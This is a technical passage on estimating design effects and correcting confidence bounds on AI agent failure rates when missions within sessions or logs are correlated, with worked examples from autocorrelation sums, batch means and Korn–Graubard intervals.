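The table shows this effect for an agent with a 5% failure rate and 1,000 missions. The coverage column also applies to other large samples, as long as the observed failure rate is roughly normally distributed.

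| Design effect | Effective sample size | Correct half-width (points) | Coverage of the uncorrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.35 | 95% |
| 1.15 | 870 | 1.45 | 93% |
| 1.5 | 667 | 1.65 | 89% |
| 2 | 500 | 1.91 | 83% |
| 3 | 333 | 2.34 | 74% |
| 9 | 111 | 4.05 | 49% |

A D of 1.15 reduces coverage only slightly. At a D of 1.5, the interval misses the true rate 11% of the time, more than twice the nominal 5%, even though its half-width is less than a fifth too small. Coverage falls at a similar pace for a one-sided upper bound, the usual form of a certificate. A nominal 95% bound covers the true rate about 91% of the time at a D of 1.5 and 83% at a D of 3.

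Correlations can also be negative, which makes D less than 1. For example, an agent that writes down why it failed and reads the note before its next mission might seldom fail twice in a row. But when failures are rare, this narrows the interval only slightly. In the two-state chain, D is lowest when the agent never fails twice in a row, and it then equals 1 − 2p. At a failure rate of 5%, D is 0.90, and the half-width shrinks only from 1.35 to 1.28 points.

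*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports design effects for 19 combinations of agent and test condition. The largest was 1.148. Many were below 1, which the paper attributes to mild negative dependence. These low values may just be due to chance, since estimates from independent missions would also fall below 1 about half the time. Narrowing an interval because of such a value would be unwise.

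### Sessions and their ceiling

Often the dependence comes from sessions, such as days or seeds. Suppose every session has b missions, any two of them have the same correlation, and missions from different sessions are independent. Each row of the correlation table then contains a 1 for the mission itself, b−1 copies of the intraclass correlation, and zeros. All the rows have the same total, so

D = 1 + (b − 1) × intraclass correlation.

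This formula gives the design effect of 3.75 that Chen and colleagues found for runs on the same seeds. The result holds even though the pairwise correlations in their data were far from equal. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the variance depends only on the average correlation over all pairs.

Even a small correlation between missions produces a large design effect when sessions are long. With 200 missions per session, an intraclass correlation of 0.01 gives a D of about 3.

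Making sessions longer also runs into a limit. With S sessions of b missions, the effective sample size is Sb divided by D. As b grows, D grows almost in proportion, and the effective sample size approaches

S / (intraclass correlation)

without ever exceeding it. With 20 sessions and a correlation of 0.1, the ceiling is 200. Fifty missions per session, 1,000 in all, are worth 169 independent ones. Five hundred per session, 10,000 in all, are worth 196. Had the evaluator spread the original 1,000 missions over 100 sessions of ten, they would have been worth 526.

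Evaluators often reach this ceiling by repeating tasks, because repeated runs of one task form a session when p describes a wider pool of tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between such runs, usually using 64 runs per question. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tool use, the correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. At the lower value, 64 runs of one question give as much information about p as 3.2 runs of different questions, and at the higher value, as much as 1.3.

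Mustahsan and colleagues consider a high correlation desirable because it means the agent behaves consistently on each task. They still advise spreading a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible, and calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each can give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

Yet one of the standard errors they recommend divides by the total number of runs, as if every run were independent. An agent based on GPT-4o answered 6.6% of the 26 hardest GAIA questions correctly, over 64 runs of each. That formula gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. With their correlation of 0.304, D is about 20, and the standard error for generalizing to similar questions is 2.7 points. The variance formula behind their advice on budgets correctly gives 2.7 points.

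The same limit applies to repeating the scoring instead of the mission. When a language model judges whether a mission passed, an evaluator may ask it several times and average the verdicts. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge each answer ten times. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the intraclass correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Under their statistical model, further verdicts on the same answer would not raise that number above two.

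Such high correlations come mainly from differences between tasks. If p covers only a fixed list of tasks, those differences no longer widen the interval, and only the correlation that remains within each task matters. Bay and Yearick estimated it for a small Llama model that attempted 500 maths problems in five separate sessions, with 256 attempts at each problem per session. Attempts at one problem in the same session had a remaining correlation of only 0.0007, which they regard as practically zero. That is nearly right for 256 attempts, where D would be about 1.2. With the same correlation and 10,000 attempts per problem in a session, D would be 8.

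### Clustered standard errors

Social scientists have long used a standard error for grouped data, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought it into language-model evaluation. The method assumes that the groups, which Miller calls clusters, are independent of one another, but they can differ in size and in how strongly the results within them are correlated. Here the clusters are sessions. For each session, the evaluator subtracts the number of failures expected at the overall failure rate from the number observed. The variance of the observed failure rate is the sum of the squared differences over all sessions, divided by n².

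Suppose 20 sessions of 50 missions produce 50 failures in total, an average of 2.5 per session. If ten sessions have no failures and ten have five, each session differs from the average by 2.5, and the squared differences add up to 125. Dividing by 1,000² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.12 percentage points. The independent-trial formula gives 0.69 percentage points, so the design effect D is about 2.6.

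Squaring a session's total accounts for dependence because it multiplies each mission's contribution by every other mission's. These products are the covariance terms that the usual formula leaves out. The result is the usual standard error if they cancel out, but if all the missions in a session always have the same outcome, each session acts as a single observation.

Miller applied the method to Anthropic's models on three benchmarks with related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. The design effect D is the square of that ratio, about 9.3, so a 95% interval that ignored the passages would contain the true score only about 48% of the time. On MGSM, which poses 250 maths problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88 and D about 3.5, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation of 0.28 between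 versions of the same problem. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10 and D about 1.2. RACE-H has about three questions per passage and DROP about 16, which probably explains part of the difference.

Those are question-and-answer tests, so the sizes are little evidence about an agent's log, but the method carries over. The evaluator has to decide what counts as a session. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) advises clustering on the unit of randomization, meaning whatever the evaluator drew at random. If the evaluator draws 20 days and runs 50 missions on each, that unit is the day. Clustering by hour would treat two hours of the same bad day as independent and make the standard error too small.

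### Sessions in an ordered log and in a shuffled one

The sum over lags and the session formula add up the same table in two ways. For example, if 20 sessions of 50 missions run one after another with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, adjacent missions nearly always belong to the same session, so their average correlation is 0.098. At a distance of 25 missions, about half the pairs come from different sessions, and the average is 0.051. At 50 or more, no two missions share a session, and the correlation is zero. With these averages, the sum over lags gives D = 5.9, the same as the session formula, 1 + 49 × 0.1.

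Someone who doesn't know about the sessions would see in this log only autocorrelation that fades over 50 missions. Shuffling the rows removes that pattern. Any two rows then have a 4.9% chance of coming from the same session, however far apart they are, so the average correlation is 0.0049 at every lag from 1 to 999. This is far too small to see against chance variation of about 0.03.

Shuffling the rows leaves the design effect at 5.9. It spreads the same 24,500 correlated pairs evenly over all distances, but the sum over 999 lags still includes all of them. Changing the order of the rows doesn't change the number of failures, so it can't change how much that number would vary if the whole evaluation were repeated.

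Sorting a results file by task name can hide sessions in the same way. If the file has a session column, the evaluator can still compute the clustered standard error, which doesn't depend on row order. If it has only start times, the evaluator can restore the original order and look for autocorrelation. If it has neither, the evaluator can't tell from the file whether the log contains 1,000 independent missions.

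## Estimating the design effect from a mission log

If the log records when each mission ran, an evaluator can estimate the design effect by substituting sample autocorrelations for the unknown ones in the sum over lags. The evaluator orders the missions by time, decides which outcome counts as a failure, computes the autocorrelations up to a maximum lag K, and adds them up. Choosing K is the hard part, because the sum must include enough lags to capture slowly decaying dependence without adding too much noise.

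Most methods for estimating the design effect come from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of simulations in which each random draw depends on the one before. Statisticians and physicists who run these simulations have needed to estimate design effects for decades, though usually from much longer series than a mission log.

### Order and outcome

When several missions run at once, the evaluator can sort them by start time or finish time. Start time is usually safer because it cannot depend on the mission's own outcome. Suppose 20 missions start within the same minute, passes take 10 to 20 minutes, and failures run until a 60-minute limit. Sorting by finish time would then put all the failures next to each other, even if the missions were independent. Finish times can make an outage easier to see, because an outage ends many missions at the same moment. It is therefore worth looking at both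 orders, but the evaluator should decide in advance which one the reported estimate will use.

Missions from separate days should count as separate runs, because the last mission on Monday and the first on Thursday may be adjacent in the log even though they are three days apart. In *Monte Carlo errors with less errors*, Wolff pairs outcomes only within a run and then pools the pairs from all runs.

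The design effect should be estimated for the same outcome as the bound, because different outcomes in the same log can have different design effects. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its missions, one failure in ten is severe, and both rates rise and fall together between sessions, each with a standard deviation equal to half its average. In sessions of 100 missions, D is then about 2.3 for all failures but only 1.12 for severe ones, because chance accounts for more of the variation when failures are rare. Severe failures can also have the larger design effect, for example if outages cause all of them. If the bound concerns missions on which two agents both fail, the indicator should be 1 for exactly those missions, and the agents' separate design effects can't be used instead.

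### A log of 20 missions, worked by hand

```
...FFF....  ..FF......
```

Five of these 20 missions failed, so the observed failure rate is 0.25. Each failure deviates from it by +0.75 and each pass by −0.25. The squared deviations add up to 3.75.

For the lag-1 autocorrelation, the evaluator multiplies each deviation by the next one, adds the products and divides by 3.75. Two consecutive failures contribute 0.5625 to the sum, a failure and a pass contribute −0.1875, and two passes contribute 0.0625. Larger lags use the same calculation on missions that are further apart.

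| Lag | Both fail | One fails | Both pass | Sum of products | Autocorrelation | Estimate of D up to this lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1.6875 | 0.45 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 | −0.3750 | −0.10 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 7 | −1.4375 | −0.38 | 0.93 |

The last column is 1 plus twice the sum of the autocorrelations so far. It leaves out the weights (1 − k/n) from the variance formula because the autocorrelations already include them, since larger lags have fewer pairs but the divisor stays at 3.75. Some programs divide by the number of pairs instead, and their autocorrelations need the weights. The statistician Geyer, in *Introduction to MCMC*, prefers the fixed divisor because autocorrelations at large lags are very noisy and a smaller divisor makes them noisier.

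The estimate falls from 1.90 with one lag to 0.93 with three. Including all 19 lags would give exactly 0, as including every lag would for any other log. This is because the deviations from the observed failure rate always add up to zero, so the square of their sum, which equals the total of the products at all lags, is also zero. The evaluator therefore has to stop at an earlier lag, and the choice of lag affects the estimate.

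Replacing any estimate below 1 with 1 is prudent for a certified bound, because chance can produce an estimate below 1 even when missions have mild positive dependence. The exception is when a known feature of the design, such as a fixed list of easy and hard tasks, reduces the variance. In that case, the evaluator can calculate the reduction from the design. A log with no failures gives no estimate, because every deviation is zero. The next section covers that case.

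### How noisy the estimate is

If the missions are independent, each sample autocorrelation has a variance of about 1/n. Autocorrelations at different lags are nearly uncorrelated with one another, so the sum of K of them has a variance of about K/n. The estimate of D contains twice this sum, so its standard error is about

2√(K/n).

With ten lags, the standard error is 0.08 for 6,000 missions, 0.18 for 1,281 and 0.24 for 717. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* has logs of all three sizes and also sums ten lags. An estimate of 1.15 is nearly two standard errors above 1 with 6,000 missions, but well under one standard error above 1 with 717. For the log of 20 missions and three lags, the standard error is 0.77, so chance could easily account for an estimate of either 1.90 or 0.93.

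The noise is greater when missions are dependent. Wolff derives an approximate standard error for that case, which in terms of D is

2D √( (K + ½ − D/2) / n ).

At D = 1 this reduces to the formula above. With a true D of 3, 1,000 missions and 50 lags, it gives 1.3.

The estimate also tends to be slightly too low. Because p is unknown, the evaluator measures deviations from the observed failure rate. A bad stretch raises that rate, which makes its own deviations look smaller. Wolff corrects for this by multiplying the estimated variance by 1 + (2K + 1)/n, which adds about 3% for ten lags and 717 missions.

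### Testing for dependence by shuffling the log

The formula 2√(K/n) relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when failures are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 missions fail. In about 82% of random orders, no two failures are within ten missions of each other, and the ten-lag estimate is about 0.90. A single close pair raises it to about 1.30, and no value in between is possible. The formula's standard error of 0.20 is roughly right, but the estimate's distribution is far from normal.

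Shuffling gives the correct distribution for any failure count. The evaluator shuffles the outcomes 9,999 times and recomputes the estimate each time with the same K. The p-value is the share of the 10,000 logs, including the original, whose estimate is at least as large as the original's. A small p-value means the original order has more clustering than chance would usually produce.

The log of 20 missions is short enough to calculate the p-value exactly. Five failures can be arranged among 20 missions in 15,504 ways, and the failures form one or two streaks in only 496 of them. Those are the orders with a lag-1 autocorrelation of at least 0.45, so the p-value is 3.2%. With K = 3 lags, the same log gives an estimated design effect of 0.93, which is unremarkable because the average over all shuffles is 0.72. K has to be fixed before looking at the log, because an evaluator who tries several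 values could report whichever one gives the most convenient result.

Romano and Tirlea (2020) explain in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* that the test has exactly its stated error rate, for any statistic, if the outcomes are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the same outcomes was equally likely. Independent missions meet this condition if they all have the same failure rate, or if the evaluator randomized the task order, even when the tasks are very different. If the evaluator ran all the easy tasks first, the test will probably reject exchangeability even though the order did not make the estimate less precise.

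Outcomes can also be exchangeable without being independent, and the shuffle test cannot detect this kind of dependence. Examples include the effect of a server that is slow throughout the missions, and dependence within sessions in a file whose rows were already shuffled.

A small p-value is evidence against exchangeability, but it does not measure any particular autocorrelation. Romano and Tirlea show that a test based on the lag-1 autocorrelation can reject far too often when the true lag-1 value is zero but the data have other forms of dependence. An analyst could even report a positive autocorrelation when the true one is negative. Romano and Tirlea correct this in large samples by dividing the statistic by an estimate of its standard error that accounts for other forms of dependence.

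Evaluators who test many logs also need to allow for the number of tests. Among 20 logs of independent missions, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a p-value below 5%. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller, 2019) corrects for multiple tests when analyzing basketball players' hits and misses, which form a log much like an agent's. After the correction, one shooter in one experiment still had a pattern significantly inconsistent with randomness.

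### An upper limit for D

A shuffle test that finds no significant dependence doesn't show that D is 1, because the test may miss a harmful amount of dependence when the log is short. For a certified bound, the largest D still compatible with the log is more useful. The evaluator can find it by inversion, as with the Clopper–Pearson bound, raising D until an estimate as low as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time.

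Suppose 1,000 missions give a ten-lag estimate of 1.2 for D. If the true D were 1.77, Wolff's formula would give a standard error of 0.35, and an estimate of 1.2 or lower, at least 1.645 standard errors below the true value, would occur 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore about 1.77. Adding 1.645 times the null standard error of 0.20 to the estimate would give only 1.53, which is too low because the standard error grows with D.

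When failures are rare, simulation gives a better upper limit on D than the normal approximation. The evaluator can simulate logs from two-state chains with the observed failure rate and various values of D, and count how often each value produces an estimate as low as the one from the real log. With either method, the upper limit covers only dependence that appears within the chosen K lags.

### What a short sum misses

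Suppose conditions change after every 1,000 missions, and each time the failure rate takes a new random value with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. Two missions from the same stretch have a correlation of 0.05²/(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.0104. The session formula gives a D of 1 + 999 × 0.0104, or about 11.4. But a ten-lag estimate of D includes only ten correlations of about 0.01, so its expected value is about 1.2.

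For a log of 6,000 missions, the independent-trial half-width is 1.24 percentage points. Applying a design effect (D) of 1.2 widens it to 1.36, but the correct half-width is 4.19. A nominal 95% interval with a half-width of 1.36 would contain the true rate only about 48% of the time.

A larger K captures more of the dependence but makes the estimate noisier. The table, which covers the same 6,000 missions, doesn't include the downward bias that comes from measuring deviations against the observed rate instead of the true rate.

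| Largest lag K | Expected estimate (true D = 11.4) | Standard error if missions were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.26 |
| 300 | 6.3 | 0.45 |
| 999 | 11.4 | 0.82 |

The actual noise is much greater than the values in the last column, because the missions are not independent. At K = 999, Wolff's formula gives a standard error of about 9, nearly as large as D. The basic difficulty is that the log contains only six values of the changing failure rate. Even an evaluator who knew exactly when each stretch began would have to estimate a variance from six numbers, with a relative standard error of about 63%.

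A shuffle test with ten lags would detect this drift in more than half of such logs, because an excess of 0.2 is about two and a half times the null standard error. But the design effect estimated from those ten lags would still be far too small, so a confidence interval corrected with it would still be too narrow.

Wolff recommends plotting the estimate against K and checking by eye that it levels off around the chosen lag. In this example, the estimate would tend to keep rising until K was close to 1,000. A rising curve is a good reason to distrust a ten-lag estimate, although noise can hide the rise in a short log.

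### Rules for choosing the largest lag

Wolff also calculates which K to use. If correlations shrink by a factor of e every τ missions, stopping at K biases the estimate downward by a fraction of up to about e^(−K/τ). The noise is about 2√(K/n) as a fraction of D. The total error is smallest when K is roughly (τ/2) ln(n/τ). For 6,000 missions and a τ of 50, that gives a K of 120, with a bias of about 9% and noise of about 28%.

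Since τ is unknown, Wolff's automatic procedure estimates it from the estimate of D so far. It increases K one lag at a time and stops when another lag would add more noise than the bias it would remove. This works well for simulations in which one process causes most of the correlation, because a slow process then produces a large D early in the sum. But mission outcomes contain so much independent chance variation that a slow process may leave only tiny correlations. In the drift example, if every autocorrelation took its expected value, the procedure would stop at lag 3 and estimate D as 1.06.

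Physicists have met a similar problem in simulation data. *Autocorrelations in Hybrid Monte Carlo Simulations* (2010) compared errors estimated from short sections of a long simulation with the error estimated from the whole. When the autocorrelation sum was cut off in roughly Wolff's way, the estimates from short sections were always too low, sometimes by a factor of two. The remedy was to stop the sum while the autocorrelation was still clearly above the noise, then add a tail that decays as slowly as the slowest known process.

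An evaluator can apply the same remedy to a mission log if they know something about the slow process. Suppose the autocorrelation at lag 10 is clearly positive at about 0.02, and past outages suggest that bad conditions fade over about 50 missions. The lags beyond 10 then add about 2 × 0.02 × 50, or 2, to D. Because this large correction relies on one small autocorrelation and an assumed time scale, it is better used as a cautious upper estimate than as a best guess.

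*Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Geyer, 1992) proposed a different cut-off that needs no time scale. The rule adds the autocorrelations in adjacent pairs, starting with lags 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and stops before the first pair with a negative sum. In the log of 20 missions, the autocorrelations at lags 2 and 3 add up to −0.48, so the rule keeps only lag 1 and the estimate is 1.90. A refinement also caps each pair's sum at the previous pair's sum, which removes bumps caused by noise.

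The rule rests on a theorem about reversible Markov chains, which have the same statistics whether they run forwards or backwards. For any quantity computed from the state of such a chain, the true sum of each pair is positive and shrinks with the lag, so a negative estimated sum must be noise. The two-state chain is reversible, but an agent whose notes slowly fill with errors until someone clears them is not, because slow decline and sudden repair would look different in reverse. A daily cycle can also make the true correlations in a pair negative at lags of about half a day. R Documentation's *Initial Sequence Estimators*, which describes a program for the method, states the reversibility condition.

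Even where the theorem applies, the rule works poorly when drift is weak and slow. In the drift example, the true sum of each early pair is about 0.02, and the noise in its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.018. The noise therefore has at least a one-in-eight chance of making each estimated pair negative, so the rule usually ends the summation within about 20 lags. Geyer proves that the estimate will not be too low once the run is long enough, but 6,000 missions are far too few here.

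The evaluator can taper the sum instead of cutting it off abruptly. Newey and West (1986), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*, give a tapered estimate that is never negative, whereas an untapered sum can be. It multiplies the autocorrelation at lag k by 1 − k/(K + 1), so the weights fall steadily to zero. For the log of 20 missions, the tapered estimates with one, two and three lags are 1.45, 1.53 and 1.38, compared with 1.90, 1.70 and 0.93 for the plain sum.

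Tapering reduces noise by giving less weight to distant lags, but it also underweights any real correlations there. With ten lags and independent missions, it cuts the estimate's standard error by a little under half. In the drift example, it lowers the expected estimate from 1.2 to 1.1. Evaluators who taper should therefore use a larger K than they would for a plain sum.

### Batches and resampled blocks

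The method of *batch means* estimates D without estimating autocorrelations. The evaluator cuts the log into m consecutive batches of b missions and computes the failure rate of each. If the missions were independent, the variance of these rates would be about p(1−p)/b. Dividing the observed variance by that figure gives the estimate of D. This is nearly the clustered calculation from the last section, with batches in place of sessions.

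Batches have to be long enough that what happens in one has little effect on the next. For the log of 20 missions, batches of five are clearly too short. The four batches contain two, one, two and no failures, which gives an estimated D of 0.98. The estimate is this low because the streak of three failures is split between the first two batches. If the whole streak had fallen in the first batch, the estimate would have been 2.4.

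The result can be far too low. In Geyer's simulation with a true D of 199, batches of 50 gave less than a third of the variance that his own method found from the same batch averages. When nothing is known about the correlations, he recommends making the batches as long as possible while keeping 20 to 30 of them. *A Comparison of Methods for Computing Autocorrelation Time* (2010) uses about n^(1/3) batches of n^(2/3) observations, so 1,000 missions would form ten batches of 100.

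The standard confidence limit for a variance, applied to the batch rates, also gives an upper limit for D. The one-sided 95% limit is 1.88 times the estimate with 20 batches and 2.71 times with 10. These factors assume that the batch rates are independent and roughly normal, so they are unreliable if most batches contain only one or two failures.

In the drift example, 24 batches of 250 missions give an expected D of about 3.3, which is much better than the ten-lag sum but still far below 11.4. Six batches of 1,000, lined up with the changes in conditions, would give the right value on average. But with so few batches, the upper limit would be 4.4 times the estimate, and a real evaluator wouldn't know where to place the batch boundaries.

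Wolff prefers summing autocorrelations to batching because the bias shrinks faster. If the autocorrelations decay exponentially, stopping the sum at lag K leaves out an exponentially small part, whereas a batch of length b has a bias of about τ/b. For 6,000 missions and a τ of 50, the best batches are about 310 missions long, with a bias of 16% and noise of 32%. The best lag sum has a bias of 9% and noise of 28%. The difference is modest, and batches have the advantage that anyone can look at their 20 failure rates and spot a bad one.

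In the *block bootstrap*, a program draws blocks of b consecutive missions from the log at random, with replacement, and joins them into an artificial log of n missions. It records that log's failure rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The variance of the recorded rates, divided by the independent-trial variance, estimates D. Drawing single missions instead of blocks would destroy the serial dependence and give an estimate of D close to 1.

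The block bootstrap keeps the dependence within each block but breaks it at the joins, so short blocks make D too small. With overlapping blocks, the result is nearly the same as a Newey–West sum with K = b − 1, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The bootstrap also shows the shape of the distribution as well as its variance, which is useful when a few bad stretches contain most of the failures. But it can only resample conditions that occurred during the run.

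None of these methods is reliable when the log is not much longer than the span over which its outcomes are correlated. Geyer simulated a series of 10,000 values, about 50 times the lag at which its correlations became negligible. He compared three versions of his rule with batch means using 10, 20 and 30 batches. In 200 repetitions, nominal 95% intervals from the six methods covered the true average between 87.5% and 91% of the time. Batch means underestimated the variance more often and more severely than the other methods.

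Geyer proves that for a reversible chain, keeping only every tenth mission, say, and discarding the rest always makes the estimate of the average less precise. In the earlier two-state chain with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.2, 1,000 missions estimate the average as precisely as 667 independent ones. Keeping every second mission leaves 500 that are nearly independent, but they are equivalent to only about 460 independent missions.

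USAFA ECE describes a rule of thumb for navigation data, which is to thin a series until the autocorrelation between neighboring readings is 10% and treat the remaining readings as independent. For those continuous signals, the rule is conservative, giving an effective sample size about 13% below that from the standard formula. For missions, it can greatly overstate the effective sample size. In the drift example, neighboring missions have a correlation of only 1%, so all 6,000 would be counted as independent under the rule, although their effective sample size is about 530.

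### Dependence that outlasts the run

No choice of lag, batch or block can reveal a change that lasts for the entire run. *pyerrors* (2022), a software package for analysing simulation data, warns that a run too short to show the slowest process may lead to an underestimate. Geyer makes the stronger claim that if every run so far has been much too short, the runs contain no information about how long a run needs to be.

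Several runs on different days can reveal slow changes, but only if the evaluator measures deviations from the average over all runs. Agarwal and Vats (2020), in *Globally-centered autocovariances in MCMC*, recommend this average because they found that using each run's own can make sample autocorrelations from slowly changing simulations far too small. The agent in the earlier example fails 3% of its missions on most days and 13% on one day in five. On a bad day, deviations from that day's own failure rate add up to zero, so they do not show that the day was bad. Measured from the overall failure rate of 5%, that day's deviations average +8 percentage points, which correctly makes pairs of missions from that day look correlated. With 50 missions on each of 20 days and a sum over all 49 lags within a day, the estimate of D averages about 2.6.

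Wolff also checks whether the runs' averages differ more than the dependence within runs would predict. If differences that large would occur much less than 10% of the time, he treats the error estimate as suspect. In a mission log, such differences would point to something that changes between days but not within them.

Geyer argues for one very long run over many short ones, and warns against being reassured when short runs agree. He is concerned with simulations whose starting points the user has to choose. If none of those points is near an important region, every run misses it and they all give the same wrong answer. An evaluator who draws dates at random is better off, because each date is a fair sample of the year's conditions, but can still miss rare conditions. If one day in a hundred is disastrous, 20 random days have an 82% chance of including no disastrous days.

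## Turning a design effect into a bound on the failure rate

An evaluator who has a value for D can build it into the Clopper–Pearson bound by shrinking the log. If x of n missions failed, the evaluator divides both numbers by D and computes the bound as if x/D failures had occurred in n/D independent missions. The one-sided 95% upper limit is then the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters

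x/D + 1 and (n − x)/D.

In the running example, 50 of 1,000 missions failed. Dividing both counts by a design effect of 1.5 gives 33.3 failures in 666.7 missions, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 6.29% to 6.62%. The lower limit on the success rate falls from 93.71% to 93.38%.

The failure count and the mission count both have to be divided by D so that the observed failure rate stays at 5%. Dividing only the mission count would give 50 failures in 667 missions, a rate of 7.5%. The reduced counts can be fractions, because the parameters of a beta distribution need not be whole numbers. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) explains that the usual practice is to leave the reduced count unrounded. Rounding matters when failures are few. At a D of 1.5, a single failure in 1,000 missions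 becomes two-thirds of a failure, and the upper limit is 0.63%. Rounding the count down to zero would give 0.45%, and rounding it up to one would give 0.71%.

### A survey method that is no longer exact

The correction comes from *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Graubard and Korn, 1998). Graubard and Korn needed intervals for rare conditions in health surveys, such as HIV infection and cocaine use, where the normal approximation is poor and the sampling design rules out the ordinary binomial interval. In simulations they describe as limited, their modified interval, now called the Korn–Graubard interval, had better coverage than three alternatives, including the normal approximation. *kg nchs* (Ward, 2019) describes the US National Center for Health Statistics' use of the interval to decide which percentages are reliable enough to publish.

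Clopper and Pearson's guarantee no longer holds after the correction, because it depends on inverting the actual distribution of the failure count. The correction in effect replaces that distribution with D times a binomial count from n/D trials, which may not be a whole number (666.7 missions, for example). This substitute has the right mean, np, and the right variance, D × np(1−p), but its shape is usually somewhat wrong, so the bound is an approximation even when D is known perfectly.

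*The effect of dependence on confidence intervals for a population proportion* (Miao and Gastwirth, 2004, *The American Statistician*) addresses this kind of problem. Coverage can be calculated directly for the two-state chain, in which only the previous outcome matters. Suppose a failure is followed by another failure 20% of the time, so that r is 0.2 and D is about 1.5 when failures are rare. An evaluator computes a nominal 95% upper bound from 1,000 missions. If the evaluator ignores the dependence, the bound can fall below the true rate about 9% of the time. If the evaluator divides by the correct D, this happens at most 3.7% of the time for true rates up to 0.94%, and the figure approaches 5% at higher rates.

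The approximation is conservative in this example because the substitute distribution models failures as if they always arrived in blocks of D, here 1.5, while real streaks vary in length. Most real streaks are a single failure and a few are long, so a log with very few failures is less likely than the substitute distribution implies.

### Many failures, a few, or none

A given design effect widens a bound by very different amounts depending on the number of failures in the log. The table shows one-sided 95% upper limits for 1,000 missions.

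| Failures in 1,000 | Upper limit at D = 1 | Upper limit at D = 1.5 | Growth of the limit | Growth of the margin above the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.29% | 6.62% | 1.05 times | 1.26 times |
| 3 | 0.77% | 0.94% | 1.22 times | 1.35 times |
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.45% | 1.50 times | 1.50 times |

With 50 failures, most of the upper limit is the observed rate of 5%, which D does not change. Only the margin above that rate grows, roughly in proportion to the standard error, and so to √D. For D = 1.5, √D is 1.22, close to the 1.26 in the table.

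When there are no failures, the observed rate is zero, so the upper limit consists entirely of the margin of error. The limit is 1 − 0.05^(D/n), which is close to 3D/n when D/n is small, so it grows roughly in proportion to D. With D = 1.5, an evaluator used to multiplying error bars by √D would multiply the uncorrected limit of 0.30% by 1.22 and report 0.37%, but the corrected formula gives 0.45%.

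At a given observed failure rate, reaching a given bound takes D times as many missions as it would if missions were independent, whether failures are common or absent. For example, showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails in less than 0.1% of missions takes 2,995 missions without a failure if they are independent, and 4,492 if D is 1.5.

Such a plan often rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would complete 2,995 independent missions without a failure only 22% of the time. Allowing up to three failures raises its chance of passing to 46% but requires 7,752 missions, or about 9,440 if the evaluator corrects for a D of 1.5. The evaluator has to fix the number of missions and permitted failures beforehand, because adding missions until the bound looks good would break the guarantee even if the missions were independent.

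### When D is an estimate

The calculations so far treat D as known, but the evaluator often estimates it from the same log that supplies the failure count. Errors in the estimates of D and the failure rate then tend to occur together. A log that happens to miss most of the bad patches has too few failures and too little clustering, and both make the upper limit too low.

The agent that fails 3% of its missions on most days and 13% on one day in five has a yearly failure rate of 5%. If an evaluator runs 50 missions on each of 20 randomly chosen days, the true D for the yearly rate is about 2.65. But in about 7% of such evaluations, the 20 days include at most one bad day. A typical log with one bad day has 35 failures. The D estimated from it is about 1.7, which gives an upper limit of 5.0%. In such logs, the upper limit is about as likely to miss the true rate as to cover it. With the true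 D, the upper limit from the same 35 failures would be 5.5%.

Franco and colleagues simulated populations with 648 combinations of sample size, cluster size, correlation and other features, and drew 10,000 samples from each. They compared eight kinds of interval, including Clopper–Pearson. When the samples were clustered and the design effect had to be estimated in the simple way, all eight covered the true proportion less often than they should. Coverage was worst when the expected number of positive cases was small. They conclude that the main cause was uncertainty about the effective sample size.

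An earlier simulation supports that diagnosis. *Coverage Properties of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2014) used clusters of three and computed each interval with both the true design effect and an estimate. The Clopper–Pearson interval tended to cover the true proportion too often when computed with the true design effect, but in some cases covered it too rarely when computed with the estimate. CDC describes the Korn–Graubard interval as "generally conservative" in *Health, United States*, but an evaluator should not rely on that when the design effect is estimated from a few sessions.

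Graubard and Korn included an adjustment for this. It uses the t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, to allow for a variance estimated from limited data. The evaluator multiplies the effective sample size by

( t with n − 1 degrees of freedom / t with d degrees of freedom )²,

where d is the number of sessions minus the number of strata. Strata are parts of the population that the evaluator samples separately, such as weekdays and weekends. If there is only one stratum, d is one less than the number of sessions. For a one-sided 95% bound, both t values are 95% quantiles. With 1,000 missions, the factor is 0.96 for 50 sessions, 0.91 for 20, 0.81 for ten and 0.60 for five.

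In the earlier log of 20 sessions with 50 missions each, ten sessions had five failures and ten had none. The estimated D was 2.63, which gives an effective sample size of 380. The t factor reduces this to about 345, with 17.2 failures. The upper limit rises from 6.29% without correction to 7.25% with D alone and 7.39% with both D and the t factor. In the log with only one bad day, the t factor raises the limit from 5.0% to 5.1%, so it gives little protection against an unlucky choice of days.

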